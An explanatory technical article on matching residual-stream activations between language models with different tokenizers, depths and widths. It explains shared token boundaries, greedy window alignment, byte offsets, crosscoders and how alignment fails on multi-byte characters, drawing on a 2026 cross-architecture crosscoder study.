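# Matching activations across language models with different tokenizers, layers and architectures

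## What does it take to pair the activations of two language models?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. To calculate those probabilities, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, which interpretability researchers study to learn what the network represents. Model diffing is the branch of interpretability that compares two models' internal representations to find how they differ. This requires knowing which vector of activations in one model corresponds to a given vector in the other. Matching them is almost automatic for two versions of the same model, but not for models that different companies trained from scratch. A bad match can produce apparent differences that come from the matching and not from the models.

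### One sentence, two models

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. If model A's vocabulary has an entry for "1989" and model B's does not, the sentence "The wall fell in 1989." could become six tokens for A (The, wall, fell, in, 1989 and the full stop) and seven for B, with the year split into "198" and "9". The split year comes from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), which is the running example from here on.

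Each model then looks up a starting vector for every token. The length of this vector is the model's width, written $d$, and it stays the same all the way through. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind all the models discussed here, each layer does two jobs: attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward network computes on each position separately. Neither job overwrites the vector. Both add to it. If $h_t^{\ell}$ is the vector at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $u_t^{\ell}$ is what that layer computed, then

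$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + u_t^{\ell}$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation here means the stream's value at one layer for one token position. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the activations at the last layer.

Now give A 32 layers and B 36, which are realistic numbers. The sentence produces 6 × 32 = 192 activations in A and 7 × 36 = 252 in B, so there are 48,384 ways to pick one from each. Almost all of these combinations are worthless as pairs (A's second layer at "The" against B's thirtieth at the full stop, say). The researcher wants a dataset

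$$D = \{(x_A^{(n)}, x_B^{(n)})\}_{n=1}^{N}, \qquad x_A^{(n)} \in \mathbb{R}^{d_A},\; x_B^{(n)} \in \mathbb{R}^{d_B}$$

in which both members of every pair come from the same text, and from places in the two networks that it makes sense to compare. Getting there takes three choices.

One choice is which token positions to pair. If A encodes "1989" as one token and B splits it into "198" and "9", pairing "1989" with "198" would compare different inputs. Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so B's activation at "198" doesn't depend on the last digit. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead pair the last tokens of the shortest matching stretches of text, which matches "1989" in A with "9" in B.

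Pairing activations also requires choosing which layers to match, and the architecture doesn't determine that choice. If A has 32 layers and B has 36, layer 16 of A might correspond to layer 16 of B, since both come after sixteen rounds of computation, or to layer 18, since each is halfway through its model.

Finally, a researcher needs a function that maps one model's vectors into the other's space, or maps both models' vectors into a third space. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ differ, the researcher can't subtract one vector from the other or measure the angle between them without such a function. The choice of function concerns how to use the pairs, not which pairs to collect.

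### Why a finetune is the easy case

Until recently, published model diffing mostly compared a base model with its finetune, which is the same network after further training on, for example, conversations with an assistant. For such a pair, all three choices are nearly automatic. Both models use the same tokenizer, so token 5 in one matches token 5 in the other. They have the same number of layers, so layer 16 matches layer 16. They also have the same width, and because the finetune started from the base model's weights, a direction that meant something in the base model usually means much the same in the finetune.

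There is decent evidence for that last point. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compared the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with the same layer of its base model by learning a joint dictionary of one million directions. Between four and five thousand entries were specific to each model, and the rest were shared. For almost all of the shared entries, the two models' directions lined up closely. For a few thousand, the correlation was very low or even negative, and the researchers suspected that these were old concepts that the finetuned model used in a new way. So even in the easy case the coordinates don't match perfectly, but they match well enough to make comparing vectors directly informative.

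When two models are trained separately, their tokenizers and depths can differ, and coordinate 17 of one has no particular relation to coordinate 17 of the other, even if the models have the same width. One could rotate every vector in a model's residual stream and get exactly the same outputs by adjusting the normalization steps and every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. So nothing makes two training runs from different random starting points settle on the same orientation.

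Jiralerspong and Bricken built this assumption into a synthetic test. They drew 2,048 random unit vectors to stand for concepts and formed A's activations as sums of a few of them. For B, they first applied a random affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) to the concept vectors. This is a reasonable first model of what architecture does to representations, but an optimistic one, because real models might differ in ways that no affine map can undo. The synthetic pairs are also correct by construction, because the same draw of concepts generates both members. The test can therefore show whether a method finds differences given good pairs, but not whether the pairs from real models are good.

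### What researchers do with the pairs

The simplest use is to fit a linear map from A to B by least squares:

$$\min_{W,\,b} \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left\| x_B^{(n)} - \left(W x_A^{(n)} + b\right) \right\|^2$$

$W$ has $d_B$ rows and $d_A$ columns, so the two models can have different widths. For widths of 2,880 and 4,096 it has about 11.8 million entries, which is one reason a few thousand pairs are too few. The idea is an older one, known as model stitching. In work that Lindsey and colleagues date to 2015, researchers fed one network's representations into the middle of another through a translation layer and checked whether the second network still functioned. Jiralerspong and Bricken use such a map as an outside check. They carry a direction from one model into the other and test whether it has a similar effect on the text the second model generates.

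A researcher can also skip the map and match individual neurons by correlation. Here a neuron is a single coordinate of an activation, either in the residual stream or inside a feed-forward network. For neuron $i$ of A and neuron $j$ of B, one computes

$$r_{ij} = \operatorname{corr}_n\left(x_{A,i}^{(n)},\, x_{B,j}^{(n)}\right)$$

over all the pairs, and takes as the match for $i$ whichever $j$ has the highest value. Lindsey and colleagues mention early work by Li and colleagues on "convergent learning", which looked for neurons with similar behaviour in different networks. Correlation ignores scale and doesn't need equal widths. Its weakness is that models often spread one concept over many neurons, and then no single neuron in B has to resemble any single neuron in A.

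Crosscoders are the most ambitious of the three. They grew out of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary's entries are called latents, and ideally each one represents a recognisable concept. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in a preliminary research note in October 2024, initially for use within a single model. A concept often persists in the residual stream for many layers, and separate autoencoders would list it again at each one, so the team trained one dictionary on all the layers at once. They noted that the same construction works across models, but that for very different models "we may not know what the analogous layers to compare" are.

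With two models the crosscoder first turns a pair into a single list of latent activations,

$$f = \sigma\left(W_e^A x_A + W_e^B x_B + b_e\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. It then reconstructs each model's activation from that one list with a separate decoder: $\hat{x}_m = W_d^m f + b^m$ for $m = A, B$. Write $d_i^m$ for the decoder vector of latent $i$ in model $m$. The training loss, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, state it, is

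$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\; \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \|x_m - \hat{x}_m\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \|d_i^m\| \;\right]$$

The left-hand term is the joint reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is a penalty that keeps the number of active latents small. Jiralerspong and Bricken drop the penalty and enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the strongest latent activations in each batch, an average of 200 per pair.

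The loss links the two models only through the shared list $f$ and never compares $x_A$ with $x_B$ directly. A latent therefore counts as "the same" in both models when it is active on the same data, even if its direction differs between them. This makes crosscoders suitable for unrelated coordinate systems, but also heavily dependent on the pairing. If the two activations come from mismatched places in the text, a common latent has less to capture, and the crosscoder will probably use separate latents for each model.

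Separate latents are exactly what a model differ is looking for. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm,

$$\mathcal{R}_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

which is near 1 if latent $i$ contributes only to A's reconstruction, near 0 if it contributes only to B's, and near 0.5 if both models use it equally. On a base model and its finetune, the values fall into three clear clumps at those points.

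Latents separated less clearly into shared and model-specific ones when the two models had been trained independently. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on such a pair, the 500 latents most tilted towards one model averaged only 0.89, and the 500 most tilted towards the other averaged 0.17. The loss partly explains this. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so if a latent lowers the loss at all, a shared one lowers it twice as much. Training therefore favours shared latents when the dictionary's size is limited.

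Jiralerspong and Bricken address this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In their "dedicated feature crosscoder", 5% of the 131,072 latents can only encode and reconstruct model A's activations, another 5% only model B's, and the remaining 90% are shared. On the synthetic data, this version recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but it usually also produced more false positives.

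### The running example

New models often have a new architecture, so an auditor who can only compare a model with its own earlier version cannot diff many of the releases that most need checking. Comparing a new release with a familiar, independently trained model can also expose behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

That was Jiralerspong and Bricken's motive, and their paper of February 2026 reports the first use of crosscoders across architectures. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. (8B and 20B are parameter counts, in billions.) For each comparison they collected 100 million aligned pairs from the residual stream at one middle layer of each model. In the second comparison, these were layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model. Half of the text came from FineWeb, a collection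 of web pages, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 2,048 pairs, or roughly two passes over the data. All of this took little compute by the standards of the field. Collecting the activations took three H100 processors about a day per comparison, and training a crosscoder took one H100 another day.

The four models differ as follows.

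| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (tokens) | 128,000 | 151,669 | 201,088 | 151,643 |
| Layers | 32 | 36 | 24 | 36 |
| Width | 4,096 | 4,096 | 2,880 | 4,096 |
| Attention | Grouped-query, full | Grouped-query, full | Grouped-query, alternating between a 128-token window and full | Grouped-query, full |
| Query / key-value heads | 32 / 8 | 32 / 8 | 64 / 8 | 32 / 8 |
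| Feed-forward design | Dense | Dense | 32 experts, 4 active per token | Dense |

The Llama figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the GPT-OSS-20B figures come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For Qwen3-8B, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives every figure except the width, which is in the configuration file that Qwen publishes with the model. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several attention heads share one set of keys and values. A dense model uses all of its feed-forward weights on every token, while a mixture of experts such as GPT-OSS-20B has a router that selects only a few small networks for each token.

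The vocabulary sizes depend on what one counts. Qwen's configuration file gives 151,936, not 151,669, presumably because the lookup table has some unused rows. Jiralerspong and Bricken give 199,998 for GPT-OSS-20B, about a thousand fewer than OpenAI does, and the 151,643 for the DeepSeek model is also theirs. They probably left out special tokens, such as the markers that separate the turns of a chat. Leaving these out makes no difference for ordinary prose, but it may matter for chat, which is half of their data.

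Two of the four models are related, which the last column does not show. DeepSeek says that its 8B model has the same architecture as Qwen3-8B, and that it made the model by training Qwen's base model further on reasoning text from its own much larger R1-0528. The four models therefore come from three independent pretraining runs.

In the Llama–Qwen comparison, one of Jiralerspong and Bricken's main findings was a latent exclusive to Qwen3-8B that controls how closely the model's answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. They steered the model by adding the latent's direction to its activations during generation, which turned its answers into propaganda. Subtracting the direction eased the censorship. They also found a similar latent in the DeepSeek model, which they treat as a replication in a separate model. This result replicates the method with a different partner model and tokenizer,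 but because the DeepSeek and Qwen models share a base, it is weaker evidence that the latent turns up in independently trained Chinese models.

Other findings had no such overlap. Llama had an exclusive latent for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS-20B had one that controls its refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, which the researchers had not expected. They report that most latents in the exclusive partitions did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screen, followed by other tests. "Exclusive" describes only how a model represents a concept. Llama may well have the concept of Party loyalty but, on their account, lacks a single direction for it that corresponds linearly to Qwen's.

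GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model are much harder to pair than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The Llama and Qwen models are both dense, have the same width and arrangement of attention heads, and differ by only four layers, so the tokenizer is the main obstacle between them. GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model differ in every row of the table.

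## How are tokens from two different vocabularies matched?

The date "20261206" is enough to compare the ways researchers match tokens when two tokenizers split the same text in different places. A hypothetical model A groups digits in threes from the left, which gives "202", "612" and "06", ending after characters 3, 6 and 8. A hypothetical model B groups them in twos, which gives "20", "26", "12" and "06", ending after characters 2, 4, 6 and 8.

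### Shared boundaries

Most methods look for shared boundaries, the points where both tokenizers end a token. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the two sets of end positions, then

$$E_A \cap E_B = \{3, 6, 8\} \cap \{2, 4, 6, 8\} = \{6, 8\}$$

Seven tokens therefore yield two pairs, A's "612" with B's "12" and A's "06" with B's "06". The activations at A's "202" and at B's "20" and "26" go unused. The number of pairs can't exceed the number of tokens in the shorter sequence. It reaches that limit when one tokenizer's boundaries include all of the other's, for example when one model reads single bytes.

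These points are preferable because attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so at character 6 both models have processed exactly "202612" and are about to predict what follows. If the researcher paired "202" with "20" instead, A would have processed one more digit than B, and a method that searches for differences could report that digit as a difference between the models.

The same condition appears in work on distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's predictions. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) states it formally. Write $T_A(x)$ for A's token sequence on text $x$, and $D$ for the function that turns tokens back into text. Tokens $i$ to $j$ of A are comparable with tokens $k$ to $l$ of B only if

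$$D(T_A(x)_{:i}) = D(T_B(x)_{:k}) \quad \text{and} \quad D(T_A(x)_{i:j}) = D(T_B(x)_{k:l})$$

In words, the text before the two stretches must be identical, and so must the text inside them.

The same paper discusses a limit to this argument. The way a tokenizer splits a text can reveal what comes next, which the paper calls tokenization bias. If a vocabulary contains "World" as a token, then a sequence ending in "Worl" implies that the next letter isn't "d". The same problem occurs with the date. A groups digits in threes, so the two-digit token "06" can only appear at the end of a run of digits, and A can learn during training that the number ends at character 8. B's "06" doesn't indicate this. At that boundary, both models have processed the same text, but A has slightly more information about what comes next.

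The paper removes part of this bias from probabilities by multiplying the probability of each stretch by the probability that the next token starts with a space or another character that marks a word boundary. Activations have no equivalent correction. The paper also tries keeping only stretches where the two tokenizers' biases are similar, and that filter could work for activations too.

### Growing windows of decoded text

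Jiralerspong and Bricken find the shared boundaries by comparing strings. Their algorithm keeps a window of tokens for each model and extends whichever window has the shorter text until the two texts match. A slightly condensed version follows.

```
i, j = 0, 0                        # next unread token in A and in B
while A and B both have tokens left:
    move i and j past special tokens and pure whitespace
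    a, b = i + 1, j + 1            # each window starts with one token
    while text(A[i:a]) != text(B[j:b]):
        if A's text is shorter and A has tokens left:   a = a + 1
        else if B has tokens left:                      b = b + 1
        else: stop, and return the pairs found so far
    keep the pair (activation at A[a-1], activation at B[b-1])
    i, j = a, b
```

In the "1989" case there is only one mismatch: the second model's window grows from "198" to "198" plus "9", and the strings agree.

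The date takes a few more steps:

1. "202" against "20": B's text is shorter, so B's window grows.
2. "202" against "2026": A's window grows.
3. "202612" against "2026": B's window grows.
4. "202612" against "202612": the strings match, and the algorithm keeps A's "612" and B's "12".
5. "06" against "06": the strings match at once.

These are the same two pairs as in the intersection above, and the two methods always agree on clean text. Both windows start at the same point in the same string, so their texts are equal exactly when they end at the same character. The algorithm advances only whichever window ends earlier, as in merging two sorted lists, so it can't skip a shared boundary.

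When the strings never agree again, the algorithm returns the matches it has found so far and drops the rest of that text. This is rare in both comparisons by Jiralerspong and Bricken.

### Matching more than two models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single sparse-autoencoder dictionary on four small models from different families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with its own tokenizer. To find positions where all four models end a token, they extended the greedy algorithm to any number of models. At each step, the algorithm lengthens the window with the shortest text. It closes the windows only when their texts all match, and then takes one activation from each model.

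Each added model can remove usable positions. Suppose a model C splits the date after characters 4 and 8. Only character 8 is now a boundary for A, B and C, so the two usable positions become one. Ognev and colleagues mention that Qwen3 and Gemma 3 give each digit its own token. Inside a number, these models have a boundary wherever any other tokenizer does, so adding them removes no positions there. The problem is mild on ordinary English, where 93% of the windows closed with a single token in every model.

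They also normalize strings before comparing them, by converting characters to a standard Unicode form, ignoring case, and collapsing runs of whitespace. Without this step, tokenizers that alter the text slightly would never produce equal strings. Normalizing also makes the match a little less exact, because two windows count as equal even if one ends after one space and the other after two.

Finally, they cap each window at 16 tokens. If the windows haven't closed by then, the algorithm keeps the positions it has already found, drops the rest of that chunk of text and starts again on the next. Without a cap, a single character that can't be matched would keep the windows growing to the end of the text.

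When a fifth model is added later, matching all five afresh could remove positions that the first four had already used for training. Ognev and colleagues therefore store the character offset of every aligned position. The new model's tokenizer splits the same text, and the software maps the resulting tokens onto the stored offsets. If the new model has no suitable token for a position, training omits that position from the new model's loss and changes nothing for the other models.

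### Why byte offsets are safer than strings

Many tokenizers work on bytes, not characters. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, a digit takes one byte but "€" takes three, and a tokenizer without a token for "€" may split it across several tokens. Decoding only a fragment of a character produces a placeholder, usually a question mark in a black diamond. Ognev and colleagues found that, because of this placeholder, the decoded text can't match another model's text until the character is complete. In scripts where split characters follow one another, the windows can reach the cap.

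A fragment can also cause a false match. Suppose A's token ends after the first byte of "€" and B's ends after the second. A standard decoder turns both fragments into the same placeholder, so the strings are equal and the algorithm accepts the pair even though the tokens end at different places. The leftover bytes then decode differently in the two models, and the windows may never match again.

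A correct match can still come later than necessary. Suppose A splits "é" into two byte tokens, B encodes it as one token, and an "s" token follows in both. A's first byte token decodes to one placeholder character and B's token to one letter, so the two texts differ but have equal length. In a tie, Jiralerspong and Bricken's pseudocode extends B's window, which then contains "és". A's window must then grow to "és" as well, so the match comes after the "s" and misses the shared boundary after "é".

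*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) avoids all this by working in bytes. Each token covers a known number of bytes, so its end position is a running total of token lengths. Intersecting the two lists of end positions gives the shared boundaries without decoding anything. For the date, the shared boundaries are again 6 and 8, because each digit is one byte.

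The running total is correct only if the tokens' bytes join to form exactly the original text. This is true of most current tokenizers, but not of older ones that replace unfamiliar characters with an "unknown" token, or of ones that rewrite the text before splitting it. In those cases, the researcher needs offsets into the original text or must use normalized strings instead. Character offsets also avoid the placeholder problem, but they can't distinguish two positions inside one character.

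### The last token or the average?

Once the boundaries are set, each window may contain several activations per model, which the researcher must reduce to one vector for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken keep the last activation, while Dravid and colleagues average the activations of every token that overlaps the window.

Write $h_A[c]$ for A's activation at the token that ends after character $c$. For the first span of the date, averaging gives

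$$\bar h_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(h_A[3] + h_A[6]\right), \qquad \bar h_B = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(h_B[2] + h_B[4] + h_B[6]\right)$$

Only $h_A[6]$ and $h_B[6]$ come from the same prefix. The other activations in each average come from points where the model had read less of the date, and those points differ between the models. The last token also has a different weight in each average, 1/2 in A and 1/3 in B. Suppose a neuron in A and its counterpart in B both have activation 6 at the last token of the span and 0 at the earlier tokens. The averages are 3 in A and 2 in B, only because the tokenizers differ. Taking only the last token's activation gives 6 in both models.

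Averaging is useful for Dravid and colleagues' purpose, which is to find neurons that respond to the same text in independently trained models. They match neurons by correlation over about 10 million tokens. If a neuron fires on the opening digits of a date and then stops, the last-token rule would record 0 in both models and lose that evidence for a match. Averaging keeps the evidence at reduced strength. They also work with neurons inside the feed-forward networks and compare one neuron's values at a time. Their robustness checks cover the matching criterion and the amount of data, but apparently not the choice to average.

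The case for using the last token is stronger for residual-stream vectors, because the model never computes the average of several activations at any single position. A crosscoder given $\bar h_B$ would have to reconstruct a blend of weakened latents for "20", "26" and "12", and the blend for A would contain different latents.

A weakness of using the last token is that its activation may contain little information about the earlier part of the window. Attention allows the model to bring information about "20" and "26" forward to "12", but the model doesn't have to do this, since later tokens can still attend to "20" and "26" directly. Jiralerspong and Bricken say they hope the final activation captures the whole window. Ognev and colleagues, who use the same rule, write more confidently that attention has summarized the text by that point. How true this is probably depends on the layer.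 In the first few layers, the model has had little opportunity to combine the tokens, so the activation at "9" may still mostly represent the digit 9 and not the year 1989.

### When every token needs a partner

A researcher building a dataset can discard tokens without a match, but that isn't possible when one model has to use another's internal state directly. As a transformer reads a prompt, it stores each token's attention keys and values in a KV cache so that it doesn't need to recompute them. In *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs*, Yun, Lim and colleagues (2026) convert one model's cache into a form that a model from another family can use, which saves the second model from processing the prompt. The converted cache must have an entry for every one of the second model's own tokens.

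Their rule uses shared character boundaries to give each receiver token the state of a single sender token, without averaging. If a receiver token ends at a shared boundary, it gets the state of the sender token that ends there. Otherwise, it gets the sender's state at the latest shared boundary before it. Receiver tokens that come before any shared boundary get the state of the sender's first token.

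Their example is the sentence "The unbelievable result." Each row below shows which tokens end after a given character.

| Character | Qwen3 token | Ministral-3 token |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | "The" | "The" |
| 9 | none | "unbel" |
| 12 | none | "iev" |
| 16 | "unbelievable" | "able" |
| 23 | "result" | "result" |
| 24 | full stop | full stop |

The positions count the space before each word. With Ministral-3 as the receiver, "unbel" and "iev" both get Qwen3's state at "The". That state is out of date because it contains nothing about the word in progress. But the alternative, Qwen3's state at "unbelievable", contains information about letters that Ministral-3 hasn't reached. With Qwen3 as the receiver, "unbelievable" gets Ministral-3's state at "able".

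Yun and colleagues measure the remaining mismatch as the average distance, in characters, between the ends of matched tokens. With Ministral-3 as the receiver, the distances are 0, 6, 9, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 2.5. Matching by index (first token with first, second with second, and the last sender token repeated at the end) gives an average of 4.5 on the same sentence. Index matching accumulates errors in longer texts, while a shared boundary resets the distance to zero.

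When A is the sender and the date starts the text, B's "12" and "06" have exact matches. B's "20" and "26" come before any shared boundary, so both get A's "202". For "20", this contradicts the rule's logic, because A's state includes a digit that B has not yet processed. If other text came first and ended at a shared boundary, "20" and "26" would instead get A's last state before the date. When B is the sender, A's "202" gets B's "20", and A's other two tokens have exact matches.

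The rule produces four pairs in one direction and three in the other, but only two in each direction are real correspondences. Someone collecting data for a crosscoder should probably drop the others, leaving the same pairs the greedy algorithm finds.

### Re-encoding one token at a time

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, also pass attention caches between models, but they match tokens one at a time instead of looking for shared boundaries. They turn each token of the receiving model into a string and encode that string by itself with the other model's tokenizer. If this produces one token, that token is the match. If it produces several, they keep the longest because it covers the most text. When they kept the first instead, the alignments were identical for more than 80% of sequences.

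Because the method looks at each token in isolation, the end positions of the date aren't enough to work out the result. One also has to assume how each tokenizer cuts a fragment. Suppose B cuts any run of digits in twos from the left, and A is the receiver:

- "202" becomes "20" and "2", and the rule keeps "20".
- "612" becomes "61" and "2", and the rule keeps "61".
- "06" stays "06".

The three tokens on B's side now spell "206106", which is a different number. B's normal tokenization of the date also contains no token "61", so there is no activation to look up. The method seems to require running B on the constructed sequence instead of its normal one, and B's activations then come from a different text than the original.

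The damage is smaller with B as the receiver. If A's vocabulary has all the two-digit numbers, "20", "26", "12" and "06" are each a single token for A. A gets the whole date, but split in a way that would have been rare in its training data.

The method can tolerate this for its own purpose because the receiving model still processes the prompt and keeps its own cache. A trained network only adds to that cache, and a learned gate can block the other model's contribution at any layer where it doesn't help. A crosscoder has no such protection because it treats every pair as two views of the same thing.

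A chat model wraps each message in its own markers, which have no counterpart in another model's format. Fu and colleagues, who say more than most about chat formatting, pad the shorter side when the number of markers differs, so that both sequences have the same length, and apply the token rule only to the messages. Yun and colleagues also treat the markers separately, and the greedy algorithm skips them. Skipping the markers avoids meaningless pairs, but the remaining activations still depend on the markers before them, so "the same prefix" in chat data means the same messages with different markers.

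### One pair per prompt

The simplest option is to use only the activation at the prompt's last token. The last tokens from both tokenizers always end at the same character, the final one in the prompt. For the date, this leaves one pair, "06" with "06".

Matching only the last token of each text suits questions about a prompt as a whole, such as whether each model is about to refuse. But it yields little data. Ognev and colleagues got 4 million aligned positions from about 11,500 chunks of text, or roughly 350 per chunk. Using only the last tokens would have left them with about 11,500 pairs. The sample would also be skewed, with no activations from the middle of a text. In a chat prompt, the last token is often a formatting marker, so the pair would compare two different markers at the point where each model starts its answer.

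The rules differ even on an ordinary word. The table shows which Ministral-3 activation each rule pairs with Qwen3's "unbelievable". For rules that have a direction, Qwen3 is the receiver.

| Rule | Ministral-3's side of the pair | Pairs in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy windows (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | "able" | 4 |
| Average over the span (Dravid and colleagues) | mean of "unbel", "iev" and "able" | 4 |
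| Latest shared boundary (Yun and colleagues) | "able" | 4 |
| Longest re-encoded piece (Fu and colleagues) | "unbel" | 4 |
| Last token of the prompt | none | 1 |

The entry for re-encoding assumes that Ministral-3 splits the word the same way when it stands alone. "Unbel" is the longest token, but the model computes its activation before it has processed the rest of the word.

### Why probabilities are easier to align than vectors

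Distillation across tokenizers starts from the same windows but needs something different from them. It compares how much probability each model gives to a piece of text, and probabilities combine exactly. For the first window of the date, the two quantities are

$$p_A(202)\; p_A(612 \mid 202) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_B(20)\; p_B(26 \mid 20)\; p_B(12 \mid 2026)$$

Apart from tokenization bias, each product is that model's probability for "202612". Every token contributes, and it doesn't matter that one model splits the string into two tokens and the other into three.

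Each window yields only one number per model. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* points out that this provides much less information than a comparison over a whole shared vocabulary. To compensate, it offers an optional second loss that pulls the two models' hidden states together through a learned projection. It applies this loss at the end of each matched window, following the same last-token rule.

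Some methods need a value for every token, so they use a cruder split. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for models with different tokenizers to learn from each other's answers during training. The method adds up one model's log-probabilities within each word and divides the total equally among the other model's tokens for that word. This preserves the total, but the equal shares are only a guess. If A's three tokens for the date have log-probabilities of −3, −4 and −1, the total is −8 and each of B's four tokens gets −2.

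*TITOK* (Jung and Kim, 2025) transfers from one tokenizer's tokens to another's a mark for whether each token is worth training on. It copies the mark when one token matches one, repeats it when one matches several, and averages the marks when several match one. When several match several, it averages the marks and repeats the result. For example, if the first tokenizer splits "202612" into "202" with a mark of 1 and "612" with a mark of 0, the second tokenizer's "20", "26" and "12" each get 0.5.

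These rules work acceptably because a mark or a log-probability is a single number with the same meaning in both models. No known formula, including addition, turns A's activations at "202" and "612" into the activation A would have had if "202612" were one token.

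## What does token matching lose or distort?

Token matching loses very little on English web pages. Ognev and colleagues matched their four models over 11,505 chunks of educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, and 99.92% of the chunks aligned fully. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 1,000 samples from their mixture of web pages and chats. Llama's tokens aligned fully with Qwen's on 992 of them, and GPT-OSS-20B's aligned fully with the DeepSeek model's on 991.

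These rates are hard to interpret because they count whole texts. A text whose alignment fails near the end still yields pairs for everything before that point, and a text that aligns to the end can leave many activations unpaired. Ognev and colleagues also give counts showing what happened to each model's tokens.

| | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | OLMo 2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that became aligned positions | 91.2% | 93.3% | 91.1% | 91.6% |
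| Average tokens per window | 1.075 | 1.048 | 1.060 | 1.054 |
| Tokens unused inside windows | 6.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 4.9% |

The last row follows from the other two. A Qwen3 window has 1.075 tokens on average and only one supplies an activation, so an average of 0.075 tokens per window go unused. Nearly all the remaining tokens are special tokens and whitespace, which the algorithm skips. The text dropped after failed matches is only 0.05% of tokens, so successful windows discard about a hundred times as many activations as failures do.

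### Characters that break the match

Nine chunks failed in Ognev and colleagues' run, and all of them hit the limit of 16 tokens per window. Five contained Khmer phrases, one a Hebrew word with vowel points, and one a Lao royal name. The other two contained a 17-digit string from a DOI, the identifier of an academic paper.

A Khmer character takes three bytes, so a byte-level tokenizer may split it into two or three tokens. One split character only delays the match, but in a run of them the delay can repeat. When the algorithm compares lengths, it counts the placeholder for an unfinished character as a full character, so it may extend another model's window too early. By the time the first model finishes its character, the other window has moved on to the next one. At two or three tokens each, six to nine such characters are enough to exceed the token limit.

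The digit strings exceed the limit because Qwen3 and Gemma 3 need 17 tokens for 17 digits. These two models have a boundary after every digit, so the window must stay open that long because Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 split the strings at different places from each other.

Few of the successful windows were long. Only 168 of the four million windows reached eight tokens in any model. Of these, 136 were digit strings such as ISBNs and timestamps, 21 were phonetic symbols, ancient Greek or heavily accented Latin text, and 10 were Chinese, Japanese or Korean text.

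In Jiralerspong and Bricken's data, most failures came from chats, which made up seven of the eight failures for Llama and Qwen and seven of the nine for the other two models. If half of the 1,000 samples were chats, as in the training data, about 1.4% of chats failed in each comparison, while 0.2% of web pages failed in the first and 0.4% in the second. The counts are too small for finer distinctions. Most of the failed texts contained unusual characters. Curly quotation marks and apostrophes appeared in three of the Llama–Qwen failures and six of those in the other comparison. The rest involved emoji, arrows and the box-drawing characters that programs use to print tables.

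Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the tokenizers handle multi-byte characters differently. A curly quote takes three bytes and a typical emoji four, and some emoji are several characters joined together, so the mechanism is probably the same as for Khmer. But curly quotes are common on the web and most evidently cause no trouble, so the match presumably fails only where a token ends partway through a quote's bytes.

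They argue that these failures hardly affect what a crosscoder can find, because a concept in a lost passage will also occur in text that aligned, and 100 million pairs leave plenty of examples. That seems right for a concept like loyalty to the Communist Party, but it's less convincing for a latent about emoji, code formatting or Korean, because those are the kinds of text that fail to align. If one model used emoji in an odd way, the training data would underrepresent the passages that show it.

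### Other languages, numbers and code

Seven of the nine matching failures that Ognev and colleagues reported came from a few foreign words in an English corpus. Such failures could be routine in a Khmer corpus. Even where matching never fails, coverage can be much lower than in English, because tokenizers differ more in how they split text in other languages.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 14 existing tokenizers on the same sentences in five languages. The table gives the lowest and highest values for three of the languages.

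| | Tokens per word | Words split into several tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.14 to 4.40 | 10% to 87% |
| Turkish | 1.69 to 6.49 | 52% to 87% |
| Farsi | 1.36 to 7.74 | 28% to 95% |

The shorter token sequence limits the number of pairs, so with the two most extreme tokenizers for Farsi, at most 18% (1.36/7.74) of the longer sequence's activations would have a partner. These extremes involve tokenizers with very small vocabularies, so two current multilingual models would match a larger share, but they would probably still yield fewer pairs per token in Farsi than in English.

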